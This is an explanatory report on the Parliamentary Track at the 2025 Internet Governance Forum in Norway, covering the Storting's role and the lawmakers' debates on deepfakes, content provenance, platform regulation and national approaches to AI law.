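# The Parliamentary Track at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum in Norway

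## What was the Parliamentary Track, and what part did the Storting play?

The Parliamentary Track is a programme for members of parliament at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly open meeting on internet policy. The 2025 track took place on 23 and 24 June in Lillestrøm, just outside Oslo, with two related sessions on 25 June. Nearly 120 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff discussed false information online, freedom of expression, the protection of children and other vulnerable users, and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). They finished with a non-binding joint declaration. The IGF's secretariat, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, and the Storting, Norway's parliament, organised the track together.

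### The forum and its mandate

The IGF grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Summary* (2025), the summit adopted the Tunis Agenda on 18 November 2005 and thereby tasked the UN Secretary-General with convening a new forum for policy dialogue. The forum first met from 30 October to 2 November 2006, and the Lillestrøm meeting was its twentieth.

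The IGF's mandate in the Tunis Agenda covers only dialogue, in a non-binding process with no oversight function. Governments take part alongside companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups, an arrangement the UN calls multistakeholder, and these participants have no shared authority to make law. Kurtis Lindqvist, who heads ICANN, which manages domain names and internet addresses, told the opening ceremony in Lillestrøm that the IGF was "an open space for dialogue, not negotiation". He thought it still had an effect, by helping people work out ideas that they then take to bodies that make decisions. On this view, the forum matters only as far as somebody with real powers takes up what its participants discuss.

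A small secretariat within the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs runs the forum, and an advisory group appointed by the Secretary-General draws up the programme of each annual meeting. The UN General Assembly has to renew the forum's mandate. It did so for ten years on 16 December 2015, so it had to consider renewal again in 2025. It made the decision part of WSIS+20, its review of what governments and others had done in the twenty years since the summit, and set a high-level meeting for December 2025. The General Assembly had not yet decided whether the forum would continue when the parliamentarians met in Lillestrøm, where the two diplomats in charge of the review, the permanent representatives of Albania and Kenya to the UN, held a public consultation on the forum's future.

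### Why the forum has a programme for parliamentarians

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has good reason to involve legislators, since it cannot make laws itself. It has involved members of parliament since 2019, according to its programme for the track (Internet Governance Forum, 2025). In the United Nations' *Remarks at IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* (2025), Li Junhua, the UN Under-Secretary-General whose department houses the IGF secretariat, described the track's purpose as bringing legislators together with everyone else who has a stake in digital policy and law. He was explaining why the forum keeps the track, which may not be why it started it. By the nineteenth IGF, in Riyadh in December 2024, the track had taken up AI and other new technologies. The parliamentarians there adopted a document that called for inclusive regulation, quicker and more adaptable lawmaking, and parliaments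 better equipped to deal with the risks of emerging technology, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*. It also urged countries to cooperate in carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN member states had agreed earlier that year. The IPU had done some of the preparatory work two months before, when its member parliaments unanimously passed a resolution on AI's impact on democracy, human rights and the rule of law.

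The 2025 Parliamentary Track was probably the seventh, though speakers at the opening session gave different counts. According to live captions published as the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025* (2025), Sigbjørn Gjelsvik of the Storting welcomed colleagues to the seventh edition. Minutes later Chengetai Masango, head of the IGF secretariat's office, called it the sixth, and Andy Richardson of the IPU agreed. The forum does not treat its captions as an authoritative record, but a captioning error is unlikely, since two speakers gave the lower number and the printed programme has the higher one. The IGF met every year from 2019 to 2025, once entirely online because of the pandemic, which makes seven editions if each meeting had a track. Six years had passed since 2019, and Masango thanked the IPU for its collaboration over "the past six years", so the lower count may come from the age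 of that partnership, though neither he nor Richardson explained it.

By 2025, regional IGFs had also begun to hold their own parliamentary tracks. At the West African IGF in Nigeria, lawmakers discussed AI regulation and other topics, and issued a declaration on digital governance in the region. More than 20 members of parliament took part in a multi-day programme at the African IGF in Tanzania, and the IGF credits their sessions with helping to shape the parliamentary track in Lillestrøm.

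### The organisers and the programme

The secretariat, the IPU and the Storting organised the track jointly. No published document sets out exactly who was responsible for what, so their roles have to be inferred from what each visibly did.

The secretariat handled registration and online access, identified other IGF sessions that might interest parliamentarians, and agreed to include the track's final document in the IGF's summary report, which goes to UN member states.

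The IPU helped run the meeting and brought its connection to parliaments and much of the knowledge about them. Richardson, who chaired the opening, said the IPU was tracking parliaments' work on AI policy and updating its list every month. He said the list then included 37 parliaments, and that he and a colleague would spend the week asking members about work it had missed.

As the host country's parliament, the Storting was responsible only for the parliamentary part of the forum. The Norwegian government hosted the forum as a whole. Three days before it began, the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced it in *Ready for the Internet Governance Forum* (2025) as the largest UN conference ever held in Norway.

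The table gives the programme as the organisers planned it.

| Date | Session | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Welcome and introduction | How the forum works and how members can take part |
| 23 June | Digital deceit | How false information spreads online, what it does to society, and policy responses |
| 23 June | Striking the balance | Fighting cybercrime without damaging freedom of expression |
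| 23 June | Safeguarding democracy in the digital age (round table in the main hall) | Trust in elections and institutions; lessons from different regulatory approaches |
| 23 June | Visit and reception at the Storting, Oslo | The parliament's work on AI; transparent AI and democratic accountability |
| 24 June | Click with care | Protecting children, people with disabilities and marginalised groups online |
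| 24 June | From dialogue to action | Practical cooperation between parliaments and other groups |
| 24 June | Parliamentary exchange | What has and has not worked in members' own parliaments |
| 24 June | Closing | Key messages of the track |
| 25 June | Foundations of AI & Cloud Policy | Workshop for parliamentarians and officials, in partnership with Google and the IPU |
| 25 June | AI regulation: Insights from parliaments | Open session run by the IPU, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO |

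The sources differ on how long the track lasted. The programme gives 23 to 25 June, while the summary report gives 23 to 24 June and counts six sessions. The report seems to leave out the last two sessions in the table. Both appear in an annex of sessions that the secretariat recommended to parliamentarians, and the closing remarks had already taken place on the afternoon of 24 June. Without those two sessions, the five numbered sessions and the round table make six. The Google workshop seems to have been a late addition, since it is missing from the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Internet Governance Forum 2025* (2025), an earlier version of the programme.

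AI has a smaller place in this plan than one might expect from the 2024 resolution. The organisers built the two main days around false information and free expression, with special attention to children. In the published descriptions for those days, only the evening at the Storting has AI as its stated subject, so the Norwegian parliament had taken on the one item that the organisers had set aside for AI before 25 June. Speakers also raised AI in the other sessions.

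### Attendance

According to the final summary report, close to 120 members of parliament and staff attended the track. They came from more than 30 countries, and the European Parliament and the Pan-African Parliament sent representatives too. The forum as a whole had 3,435 participants on site, from 165 countries, and more than 6,000 online, which gives a total of at least 9,435. If nearly all the parliamentary visitors came in person, they made up about one in thirty of the people at the venue. (The ministry had spoken of over 6,000 people on their way to Lillestrøm, so the number who came in person was well below what it had announced.)

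The figure of 120 includes staff, and the final report does not separate them from elected members. The Internet Governance Forum's *Draft IGF 2025 Summary* (2025), issued on the last day of the meeting with preliminary statistics, reports that parliamentarians from 31 countries made up more than 2 per cent of participants. This percentage probably refers to people on site, because 2 per cent of all participants, including those online, would be about 187, which is more than the final report's total for members and staff. Two per cent of the 3,344 people then counted on site would be about 67, so the number of elected members was probably between 67 and 100, though this is a rough estimate from a rounded figure.

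Secondary accounts, including CADE's *The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2025 Summary Report* (2025), also give the figure as "more than 30 countries". CADE's article is a digest of the official report, so it does not independently confirm the number, and it mentions only "lawmakers" where the official report includes both parliamentarians and staff. The preliminary figure of 31 suggests that "more than 30" may mean only slightly more, which would be roughly a fifth of the countries with people at the venue. When welcoming newcomers, Masango mentioned Lithuania, Nepal, the United States, Zimbabwe, Montenegro, Spain and Uruguay.

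### What the Storting did

Gjelsvik, who chaired the Storting's Standing Committee on Transport and Communications, gave the track's first speech on the morning of 23 June in his home town of Lillestrøm. He had attended the IGF twice before, once as minister for digitalisation and once as a parliamentarian on the track, and told his colleagues he had found it very useful to meet other interested groups as well as fellow members. He went through the themes of the two days, thanked the secretariat and the IPU for their leadership, and said that working with them had been a pleasure for the Norwegian parliament. He gave the speech as a welcome and did not discuss Norwegian legislation or the Storting's own use of AI.

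That afternoon a second Norwegian member, Grunde Almeland, took part in the round table in the main hall with lawmakers from Barbados, California, Kenya and Tajikistan. The programme names him, and Digital Watch's *Lawmakers at IGF 2025 call for global digital safeguards* (2025) also lists him among the participants. The organisers listed no other member of the Storting as a speaker in the Lillestrøm sessions.

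The rest of the Storting's contribution took place in Oslo. A bus was to leave the conference at 16:00 and bring registered members, with at most one staff member per delegation, to the parliament building for 17:00. Svein Harberg, First Vice-President of the Storting, was to welcome them. Next came an introduction in English to the parliament's work on transparent AI and why such transparency matters for democratic accountability, followed by an hour's reception from 17:30. The welcome and introduction shared half an hour, so the talk on AI must have been short. The programme does not give the presenter's name.

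These details come from the plan for the evening. Gjelsvik told his guests that morning that he looked forward to seeing them there, but no transcript, recording, slides or Storting account of the visit has been found. Without these, it is unclear what the presenter meant by "transparent AI" in the title. In a parliament, the term could mean telling citizens when staff have used an AI tool on a document, for example, or demanding that government agencies explain decisions they have made with one.

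*Årsrapport 2025*, the annual report of the Storting's administration, dated March 2026, briefly describes the administration's approach to AI in 2025. Early that year, staff from different parts of the organisation began to coordinate its AI projects and build up expertise, which led to an action plan for the use of AI in the Storting. They looked at risks and opportunities, ran training, increased their exchanges with other parliaments and tried out various AI tools, which the passage does not name. The stated aim was a framework that would let the Storting use AI safely and responsibly where it adds value. The report's section on international work covers meetings that the administration arranged in Tromsø and Trondheim, but has no entry for the evening with the IGF's parliamentarians.

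All of this concerns the Storting's internal use of AI, not the laws it passes. Its approach was cautious and close to what the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) recommends. In guidelines from December 2024, the IPU advises parliaments to begin with small pilot projects and to follow principles including transparency, accountability and human oversight. Other parliaments were also interested in AI. In an IPU survey of 115 parliamentary chambers, the share using it rose from 10 per cent in 2020 to 29 per cent in 2024. The Storting had begun work on the action plan some months before the visitors arrived in Oslo. That work would have been a natural subject for the presentation, but we can only guess whether the presenter chose it.

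## What did lawmakers propose against disinformation and online harm?

Speakers in Lillestrøm proposed five main remedies for false information online: records that show where a picture came from, marks on AI-made content, public money for independent news media, education, and legal duties for platforms. Hardly anyone rejected these outright, but speakers disagreed about how much each could achieve, whether the state should also punish people who spread falsehoods, and what a small country can do when a platform ignores its laws.

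The UN already had a framework for the discussion, the Global Principles for Information Integrity, which Secretary-General António Guterres launched in June 2024. "Information integrity" is the UN's term for an environment where people can find reliable, varied information and speak freely. Charlotte Scaddan, the UN adviser who chaired the first session, listed the five principles, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Digital deceit* (2025). They are societal trust and resilience; healthy incentives, such as advertisers asking what content their money supports; public empowerment; independent, free and pluralistic media; and transparency and research. As she described them, none includes a call for governments to have false posts deleted.

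### How common were election deepfakes?

A deepfake is realistic video, audio or images of a person, made or altered with AI. Lindsay Gorman, who runs the technology programme at the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US policy organisation, told the session that her team had found 133 major deepfake campaigns around elections, meaning campaigns that attracted significant coverage in English. Over a third of the elections in 2024 had at least one, she said. She concluded that deepfakes were now "a fact of life" in elections.

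The published data differ slightly. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* puts the 133 cases in 30 countries and the share of elections at 39 per cent, but that share is for the period since autumn 2023, not 2024 alone. That period includes Slovakia's September 2023 election, when fake audio clips had a party leader talking about rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. Under the method set out in *Spitting Images*, the team includes a case if it drew international coverage or the attention of fact-checkers, and counts several clips with the same story as one case. The team mostly follows English-language media, so it could easily miss a fake that circulated only in a local language.

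The count probably overstates deception, though, because it includes candidates' own creative uses of AI, such as the Argentine campaign posters Gorman mentioned. GMF considers artistic promotion as much a feature of AI in elections as the intent to deceive. It also found many of the fakes, especially the images, unconvincing. The team recorded 36 cases for the 2024 US election and only four for the British one, a gap that language cannot explain because both campaigns were in English.

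The platforms saw much less of a problem, according to Camille Grenier, director of the Forum on Information and Democracy, which studies how to regulate the online information space. Technology companies had signed an accord on AI and deepfakes for the 2024 elections. When the Forum contacted them early in 2025, they replied that they had not seen "the deepfake apocalypse that everyone was talking about" (quoted from a second transcript, Digital Watch's *Digital deceit*, 2025). Grenier was complaining about this reply, and the companies have an interest in playing the problem down.

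Independent research supports them in part. The International Panel on the Information Environment (2025), a scientific body based in Zürich, collected all reported political uses of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* gives the total as 215, about four per country, and calls this much lower than expected. It describes all 215 as deepfake disinformation, but the Panel also counted uses such as voter targeting, so the number of deceptive fakes should be lower. CIVICUS (2025) concluded that the feared "deepfake election" did not happen, but that AI fakes, cruder edits and algorithmic amplification together continued to erode public trust.

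So deepfakes had become a regular part of elections by 2024, but neither count shows whether they changed any votes. Both counts are also a weak guide to elections in 2026, because they cover the tools of 2023 and 2024 and AI has advanced a great deal since.

### Provenance and watermarks

Gorman wanted to make it easier to recognise what is genuine. Content provenance is a record attached to a file that shows how somebody made it and changed it. GMF tried this out during Mexico's 2024 election with Obturador, a photojournalism agency in Mexico City, and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC). Microsoft and a smaller company, Truepic, supplied the technology. It works roughly like this:

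1. A photographer takes a picture, and software attaches a record of how and when.
2. A digital signature seals the record. If somebody later alters the picture without logging the change, picture and record no longer match, and software can detect this.
3. An editor who crops or brightens the picture with compatible software adds an entry to the record.
4. The publisher shows a logo beside the picture, and readers can open the record behind it.

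Obturador's pictures, including some of Claudia Sheinbaum casting her vote, went into an online repository. CBC used one in its coverage, with the logo and the record. Gorman compared the record to a list of ingredients, or to the references in a well-sourced article. Readers still have to decide whether to trust what they see.

Gorman admitted that adoption of provenance technology was slow. Dominique Hazael-Massieux of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, said it might stay slow because W3C's standards are voluntary and companies adopt them only when they have a reason to. W3C was reviewing provenance technology alongside other approaches, including a system from MIT that draws on existing trust between people. Hazael-Massieux asked lawmakers to help give companies a reason to adopt the standards, and warned that too much control over information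 turns into censorship.

Marjorie Buchser, a consultant on freedom of expression at UNESCO, said that whether AI made something is a separate question from whether it is trustworthy, since a person can use AI to write an accurate post. Conversely, a genuine photograph with a false caption would pass the check. The Mexican pilot also covered only still photographs, whereas GMF found images in 20 per cent of its cases and AI-generated audio in 69 per cent. Many of the fakes first spread in WhatsApp groups, where a logo on a broadcaster's website does little to help.

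A watermark is a signal that an AI company builds into its system's output and that software can later detect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, wanted watermarks on AI content and authentication built into cameras. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Safeguarding Democracy In The Digital Age* (2025), she told the round table that California had passed a watermarking law in 2024 although the technology was not ready. Legislators had set the start date some years ahead so that companies would expect a market and develop the tools. A new bill would extend the approach to cameras. The legislature had already run its own photographs through Adobe's system so that it could later prove which versions were real.

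Her state had less room to require visible labels, because the US Constitution prevents legislators from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. California had passed a law requiring political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, but it was stuck in the courts, where judges were treating the disclosure as forced speech. Grunde Almeland, the Norwegian member on the panel, had a different reservation. Norwegian news organisations had worked on similar technology with the BBC and the *New York Times*, and he thought it was useful for telling people who took a picture and where, whereas a stamp calling the picture real or fake would make the decision for them.

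California has since gone ahead, but in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 853, which postponed the start of the 2024 California AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. The act requires makers of large AI systems to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. The new bill, as signed, also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data in a file from January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer buyers the option of embedding such data from 2028.

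### News media and education

Almeland put most of his hopes in the news media. He said a Norwegian expert group on AI and elections had found that truth was becoming less relevant because AI supplies people with ever more content that confirms what they already believe. He proposed public funding, especially for small local newspapers that monitor local politicians, combined with laws that protect editors. In Norway, a newspaper's owner cannot overrule its editor or demand to see a journalist's work before publication, and the politicians who approve the funding have no say in the coverage. Without these protections, the policy would raise concerns that a government that funds the press will end up controlling it.

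Nobody on the panel objected, but Buchser had said that morning that younger people increasingly skip news websites and rely on social media feeds or AI tools. AI tools summarise the news and are bad at citing their sources, so fewer readers reach the original reporting. Subsidies can keep a newspaper in business without bringing those readers back. Norway also started with unusually high trust in its media, and its model may not work as well in countries where governments reward friendly outlets.

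Almost everyone supported teaching people media literacy, the ability to judge what they read and watch. Abdelouahab Yagoubi, an Algerian who spoke for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean, called knowledge the best weapon against manipulation. Malaysia's government aimed to teach pupils in 10,000 schools about cyberbullying and personal data, and older people about scams.

Several speakers raised doubts about literacy training. Grenier presented a review of some 3,000 academic sources from 84 countries, which found such training crucial but not enough by itself. The review found little systematic evidence of the long-term effects of such programmes, and too much of the research came from Europe and North America. Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online, thought that training in schools would take 10 to 30 years to show results.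 Anusha Rahman, a senator and former technology minister from Pakistan, objected that it is hard to educate citizens while the platforms are "brainwashing" them.

### Rules for platforms or penalties for speech

Buchser advised parliaments to regulate platforms' systems rather than individual posts. She said governments had long tried to control every piece of content and every algorithm, which is impossible and discourages people from speaking. She wanted them to focus on outcomes by asking whether a company has processes that reduce the worst harm. She also recommended voluntary commitments for technical matters that change too fast for legislation.

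The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, is the closest thing to a working example. Ines Holzegger, a member of the Austrian parliament, asked whether it went too far or not far enough. Grenier answered that it should be applied, and quickly, as Portugal still had no national law to implement it. Buchser liked its focus on systems and its heavier duties for the biggest companies, but pointed out that it depends on independent regulators, which most European countries have. In a country where the government controls the regulator, a duty to reduce "risk" could become a means of censorship.

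The second session had the same dispute about cybercrime law. Cagatay Pekyour of Meta also preferred rules for systems, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Striking the balance* (2025). Pekyour said Africa, the Middle East and Turkey had more than 120 laws on cybercrime or online content, and 90 of them held only users liable. Where platforms face heavy sanctions, they delete too much to avoid the risk. Meta gains from light regulation, but Mallory Knodel of the Global Encryption Coalition, which has no big technology companies among its members, was also wary of giving platforms more work. A law on age checks, for example, can leave them holding everyone's identity documents. Knodel defended end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, as the one technology that protects private conversation from both companies and governments.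 Ash recommended human rights reviews and expiry dates in new laws. Pavel Popescu of Romania's telecoms regulator thought that enough rules existed and that platforms failed to apply their own. He said TikTok had reported 27,000 accounts, coordinated from Russia, that tried to influence Romania's election. Iulian Lorincz, a Romanian member of parliament, blamed the country's own political parties for the disinformation and asked who would get the power to cut it off.

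Grenier argued that making it a crime to spread false information "may not be an option", because it directly threatens freedom of expression and other solutions exist. Yagoubi, who accused Russia, China and North Korea of coordinated campaigns against elections, wanted stronger laws. He spoke in French, and the two English versions differ. In Digital Watch's transcript he calls for robust legislative and ethical frameworks that respect human rights, while in the IGF's captions he wants laws "to fight back". Neither version mentions criminal penalties, so he and Grenier may not have disagreed much.

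Rahman went further. As a minister, she had introduced Pakistan's 2016 cybercrime law, which created 28 new offences, despite strong opposition from groups who feared for free speech. Her main examples were fabricated or intimate images of women. She said that in Pakistan a slur on a girl's reputation can be enough to drive her to suicide before a platform acts. The case for criminal law is stronger here than for political falsehoods, because there is an identifiable victim and a court doesn't have to decide what is true in politics. Grenier objected to making disinformation a crime, and his objection applies much less to these offences.

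Speakers in the third session discussed how laws written to protect people can hurt them. Neema Iyer, who founded a feminist digital rights organisation in Uganda, had surveyed about 3,000 women across Africa, according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Click with care* (2025). One in three had experienced online violence, yet governments had used cybercrime and data protection laws to punish women and activists. Arda Gerkens, whose Dutch authority orders companies to remove terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, thought the standard of "glorifying" an attack was too vague and was working with other European countries on a common interpretation. She saw no such doubt about child sexual abuse material. Speakers disagreed most sharply about compulsory age checks. Iyer said "absolutely not" because they give platforms more personal data, while the chair of Portugal's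 communications regulator thought that limits on children's access offline should also apply online. Iyer preferred design changes, such as asking users whether they really want to post an insult, though she acknowledged that platforms had used similar tools to hide feminists' posts.

In the fifth session, members compared what their own parliaments had done. Raoul Manuel of the Philippines warned that the authorities had used a provision of his country's 2012 cybercrime law, which critics had flagged from early on, against journalists and teachers, according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Parliamentary exchange Enhancing digital policy practices* (2025). Tsvetelina Penkova of the European Parliament replied that a judge should make such decisions, not the government. She also conceded that Bulgaria, her own country, struggled to enforce EU digital law. Yogesh Bhattarai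 said that Nepal was debating a social media bill and wanted platforms "regulated not controlled". Franco Metaza of the Mercosur parliament, a South American regional body, had proposed action against content that shames fat people and pushes girls towards eating disorders. Ashley Sauls of South Africa said that false claims of a genocide against white people had influenced the US government and led to the cancellation of a school rugby match with a British team. Members offered little evidence that any law had reduced the harm.

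### Small markets and weak protection

Many of these remedies assume that platforms will cooperate. Rahman asked why they do not, and suspected that deepfakes make them money. Grenier thought the problem was often "economic disinterest". A former Tunisian regulator had told the Forum that platforms answer the phone in Europe but do not pick up for Tunisia. Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, sits on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. She compared two deepfake intimate images the board had examined, one of an American celebrity and one of a woman in India. Meta acted quickly on the first, which the media had reported. It did not add the second to its system for detecting copies until the board raised the matter.

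Zafar Alizoda of Tajikistan made a similar argument about personal data, most clearly in Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Roundtable Safeguarding Democracy in the Digital Age* (2025). The EU's data protection law covers Europeans, but Tajikistan cannot easily enforce its own fairly similar law because its market is too small for the global platforms to care about. He wanted the platforms to treat users in every country alike.

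Marsha Caddle of Barbados said a deepfake could damage important foreign relationships for a country of about 270,000 people before anyone corrected it. Just before she flew to Norway, the prime minister's office had to warn the public about one in which the prime minister appeared to take a position towards a major world power. Barbados broadcasts parliamentary committees and nearly all of the prime minister's speeches, partly so that people know where to find the original. Caddle also wanted platforms to return to stricter verification. She said falsehoods about politicians spread freely, while platforms restrict what she can post because she is a politician.

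John Kiarie, a Kenyan member of parliament, put the argument in terms of colonial history. He said Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, had scanned poor Kenyans' irises in exchange for tokens, which he believed the company would never have done in its own country. When Kenyans complain, others tell them to write their own laws. But Kenya makes none of the cables, devices or satellites the internet runs on, and he thought it was a fallacy that African countries would catch up with Silicon Valley. He warned that without duties on the companies and the rich countries that host them, AI would condemn his people to "digital plantations", as sugar and coffee had once condemned them to real ones.

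Philippine legislators had some success in compelling platforms to attend hearings. Platform representatives skipped two hearings, saying they had no office in the country, but attended the third after members threatened them with subpoenas and arrest. Catherine Mumma, a Kenyan senator, suggested attaching conditions to the licences that governments give technology companies. Malaysia had already begun, in January 2025, to require licences for platforms with more than 8 million users there, roughly a quarter of the population. TikTok and Telegram complied, but by late June Meta and Google had not applied, according to Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister. She did not want to ban services that Malaysians find useful, and proposed that Asian countries negotiate with the platforms as a bloc.

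## How did lawmakers think AI should be regulated?

The fullest discussion of AI law at the Lillestrøm forum was an hour-long session on 25 June called "AI regulation: Insights from parliaments" (Open Forum 17). The lawmakers there agreed that AI needed legal limits but disagreed on how soon to set them. The European speaker explained a law already in force, the Egyptian wanted to start with rules about data, and the Uruguayan preferred to let larger countries regulate first.

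The IPU, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO ran the session, which the Internet Governance Forum suggested to members of parliament as an addition to the track. Parliamentarians had discussed the track's output document and closed it to comments the day before, so this debate came too late to shape it. Arda Gerkens, the Dutch regulator who had spoken about terrorist content the previous morning, moderated.

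### The European Union: duties for high-risk uses

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had followed the EU's AI Act for his centre-right group while the Parliament negotiated it. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI outright, but Voss said it concentrates on high-risk systems, which remain legal and carry extra duties because of where people use them. According to the captions in IGF's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights from Parliaments* (2025), he listed these areas:

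- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to manage the software's risks, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it, while the maker of a spam filter has none of these duties. To help businesses, the Act also provides for "sandboxes", where companies can try out new systems under a regulator's supervision.

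Voss was not entirely satisfied with the Act. He wanted it to be interpreted the same way across the EU, which he said Europe had failed to achieve with its data protection law. Otherwise, he thought, even big companies would be confused about what they had to do.

He also reported pressure to postpone the high-risk duties. The Americans had asked for a delay, and European companies probably needed more time to adapt. The EU had not decided by June 2025, but it granted the delay a year later. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the areas on Voss's list and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed areas were due to begin. The part of the Act that Voss presented as its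 core is therefore still not in operation in December 2026.

### Egypt: classify the data first

Amira Saber, a member of Egypt's House of Representatives, had introduced what she called her parliament's first bill on AI governance. She said she introduced it in March 2024, but the IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) gives the date as June 2024. She had drawn on several foreign laws, especially the EU's.

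She said the law should first classify the data that AI systems run on by how sensitive it is, and then make companies and government bodies liable accordingly. She gave the example of a hospital in a remote part of Egypt whose patient data leaks. Someone should be liable for the leak, but without a classification it is hard to say who.

The EU's categories depend mainly on what a system is for, whereas Saber's approach could cover an ordinary chatbot if its developer had used hospital records. Her approach would do less about harms that don't require sensitive data. For example, Saber described a girl in a conservative village whose life could be endangered by fake pornographic images, which anyone can make from holiday photos. But the bill seems to go further than her account of it. According to the IPU's summary, it also classifies AI systems by risk and contains measures against deepfakes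 and biased algorithms.

Saber's bill would also offer incentives for private investment in the sectors she thought Egypt needed most, such as health care, education and agriculture. Egypt's AI council could not hold government bodies to account, so the bill would give it authority over every ministry.

The bill had not become law by May 2026, when the IPU still listed it as under joint review by four committees. Other members had proposed their own bills and the government was drafting one, according to *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, a paper by the Egyptian free-expression group AFTE. Meanwhile the government relied on guidance. According to the *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Egypt's official contact added the framework to the OECD's policy database in March 2026. The newsletter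 Middle East AI News reported that the government planned to use experience with the framework to inform a future AI law.

*Sectoral Governance of AI as an Alternative to a Comprehensive Law*, by the Egyptian digital rights group Masaar, argues for separate rules in each sector rather than one comprehensive law, and warns against hasty legislation. But on 23 November 2026 Osama Madkour, a member of Egypt's parliament, called for faster passage of a comprehensive law on AI in government administration, according to Al-Shorouk's *النائب أسامة مدكور يطالب بالإسراع في إصدار تشريع متكامل* (2026). The next day Al-Shorouk reported that another member, Sahar Nasr, wanted a framework of laws and institutions for AI.

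### Uruguay: agree first, regulate later

Rodrigo Goñi, who chaired the Uruguayan parliament's committee on the future, said that all parties had approved a very general legal framework that committed them to develop regulation by consensus with companies, academics and other groups. He wanted to take time and see what happened in Europe, the United States and perhaps Brazil before his parliament went into detail, because Uruguay is a small country between Argentina and Brazil and wants to attract investment in AI.

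He pointed out that no Latin American country had yet passed a law like the European one, despite many drafts. El Salvador had adopted an AI law in February 2025, but mainly to promote the technology, and the law even exempts pilot tests from liability.

Goñi put more effort into preparing people, especially workers whose jobs AI might change. He said there was "no magic way" to face that risk, only training, and that many people did not yet know about it.

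Goñi gave no title or date for the all-party framework, and the IPU's entry for Uruguay does not mention one. It does cover two bills on deepfakes. The first would regulate fake images and voices of candidates during election campaigns, with an exception for parody, and was before the lower house in May 2026. The second would make it a crime to distribute AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent. The lower house passed it in December 2025 and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, leaving a vote of the full Senate. Uruguay has therefore moved slowly on general regulation, as Goñi wished, but faster on specific harms with easily identified victims.

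In other countries too, broad AI bills have often taken longer to pass than laws against deepfakes. The United States, Colombia and Cyprus have all passed deepfake laws since the spring of 2025. The Brazilian Senate approved a broader bill in December 2024, but it was still in the lower house as of the IPU's latest update. Viet Nam is one exception, having adopted a general AI law in December 2025.

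### Detailed statutes or short framework laws?

Nobody at the session argued for long, detailed laws, not even Voss, who had worked on one of the longest. He thought "the democratic legislature is too slow for the technology developments" and wanted a solution within three months, whereas the AI Act had taken more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Legislators could only work that fast if they wrote less, so Voss proposed a frame based on ethical values. Companies that stayed within it would know they were safe, and any that didn't would face trouble.

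Saber also favoured a broad law on data, rights and ethics, which parliament would amend as the technology changed. A speaker from the floor objected that amending a law also takes too long. He advised parliaments to keep the law simple and leave the details to a body that can change its rules more easily.

Ali, a member of Bahrain's Shura Council, the appointed upper house, said that the council had approved a law on AI. The law was much simpler than the EU AI Act, which its drafters had used as a benchmark. But he had doubts about the timing and asked whether Bahrain should slow down, since Dubai and Saudi Arabia promoted AI at a high level of government without, as far as he could see, regulating it. Saber congratulated him and answered that countries should at least classify their data.

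The Bahraini bill, as the IPU describes it, fits the framework model well. It has 38 articles, compared with 113 in the EU Act, and requires each minister to regulate AI in his or her own sector. It also forbids manipulating content without explicit consent. The Shura Council approved the bill unanimously in April 2024, but the elected lower house was still reviewing it in May 2026. In November 2025, Shura Council members received another bill, which would add penalties for harmful deepfakes to the existing cybercrime law.

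Japan has had more success with a light approach. Its government submitted a bill in February 2025, and both chambers had passed it by the end of May, close to Voss's three months. The law lets the government investigate misuse of AI, publish the names of companies and recommend corrections. These powers are much weaker than the European system, which relies on fines, and that probably made the bill easier to pass.

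Speakers said little about the drawbacks of flexible laws. If parliament passes only principles, ministers and regulators make most of the important decisions, and members have to supervise them afterwards. Short laws are also hard to reconcile with Voss's wish for a single interpretation, because general wording leaves national authorities more room to disagree.

### Investment and present harms

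Goñi feared that strict rules would drive investors away, and Saber also worried that possible fines could discourage companies. But Saber pointed out that parliaments still largely lacked assessments of the effects of AI laws. She said it was too early to know whether the EU Act had reduced private investment or sent companies to the United States.

She was right about that, because the Act had been in force for less than a year and companies did not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. Expectations alone may have changed some investment decisions, but their effect is hard to separate from that of Europe's other disadvantages, such as scarcer capital. Because of the postponement, researchers will not be able to measure the effect of the duties themselves before 2028, while governments in other countries have to decide much sooner whether to copy them.

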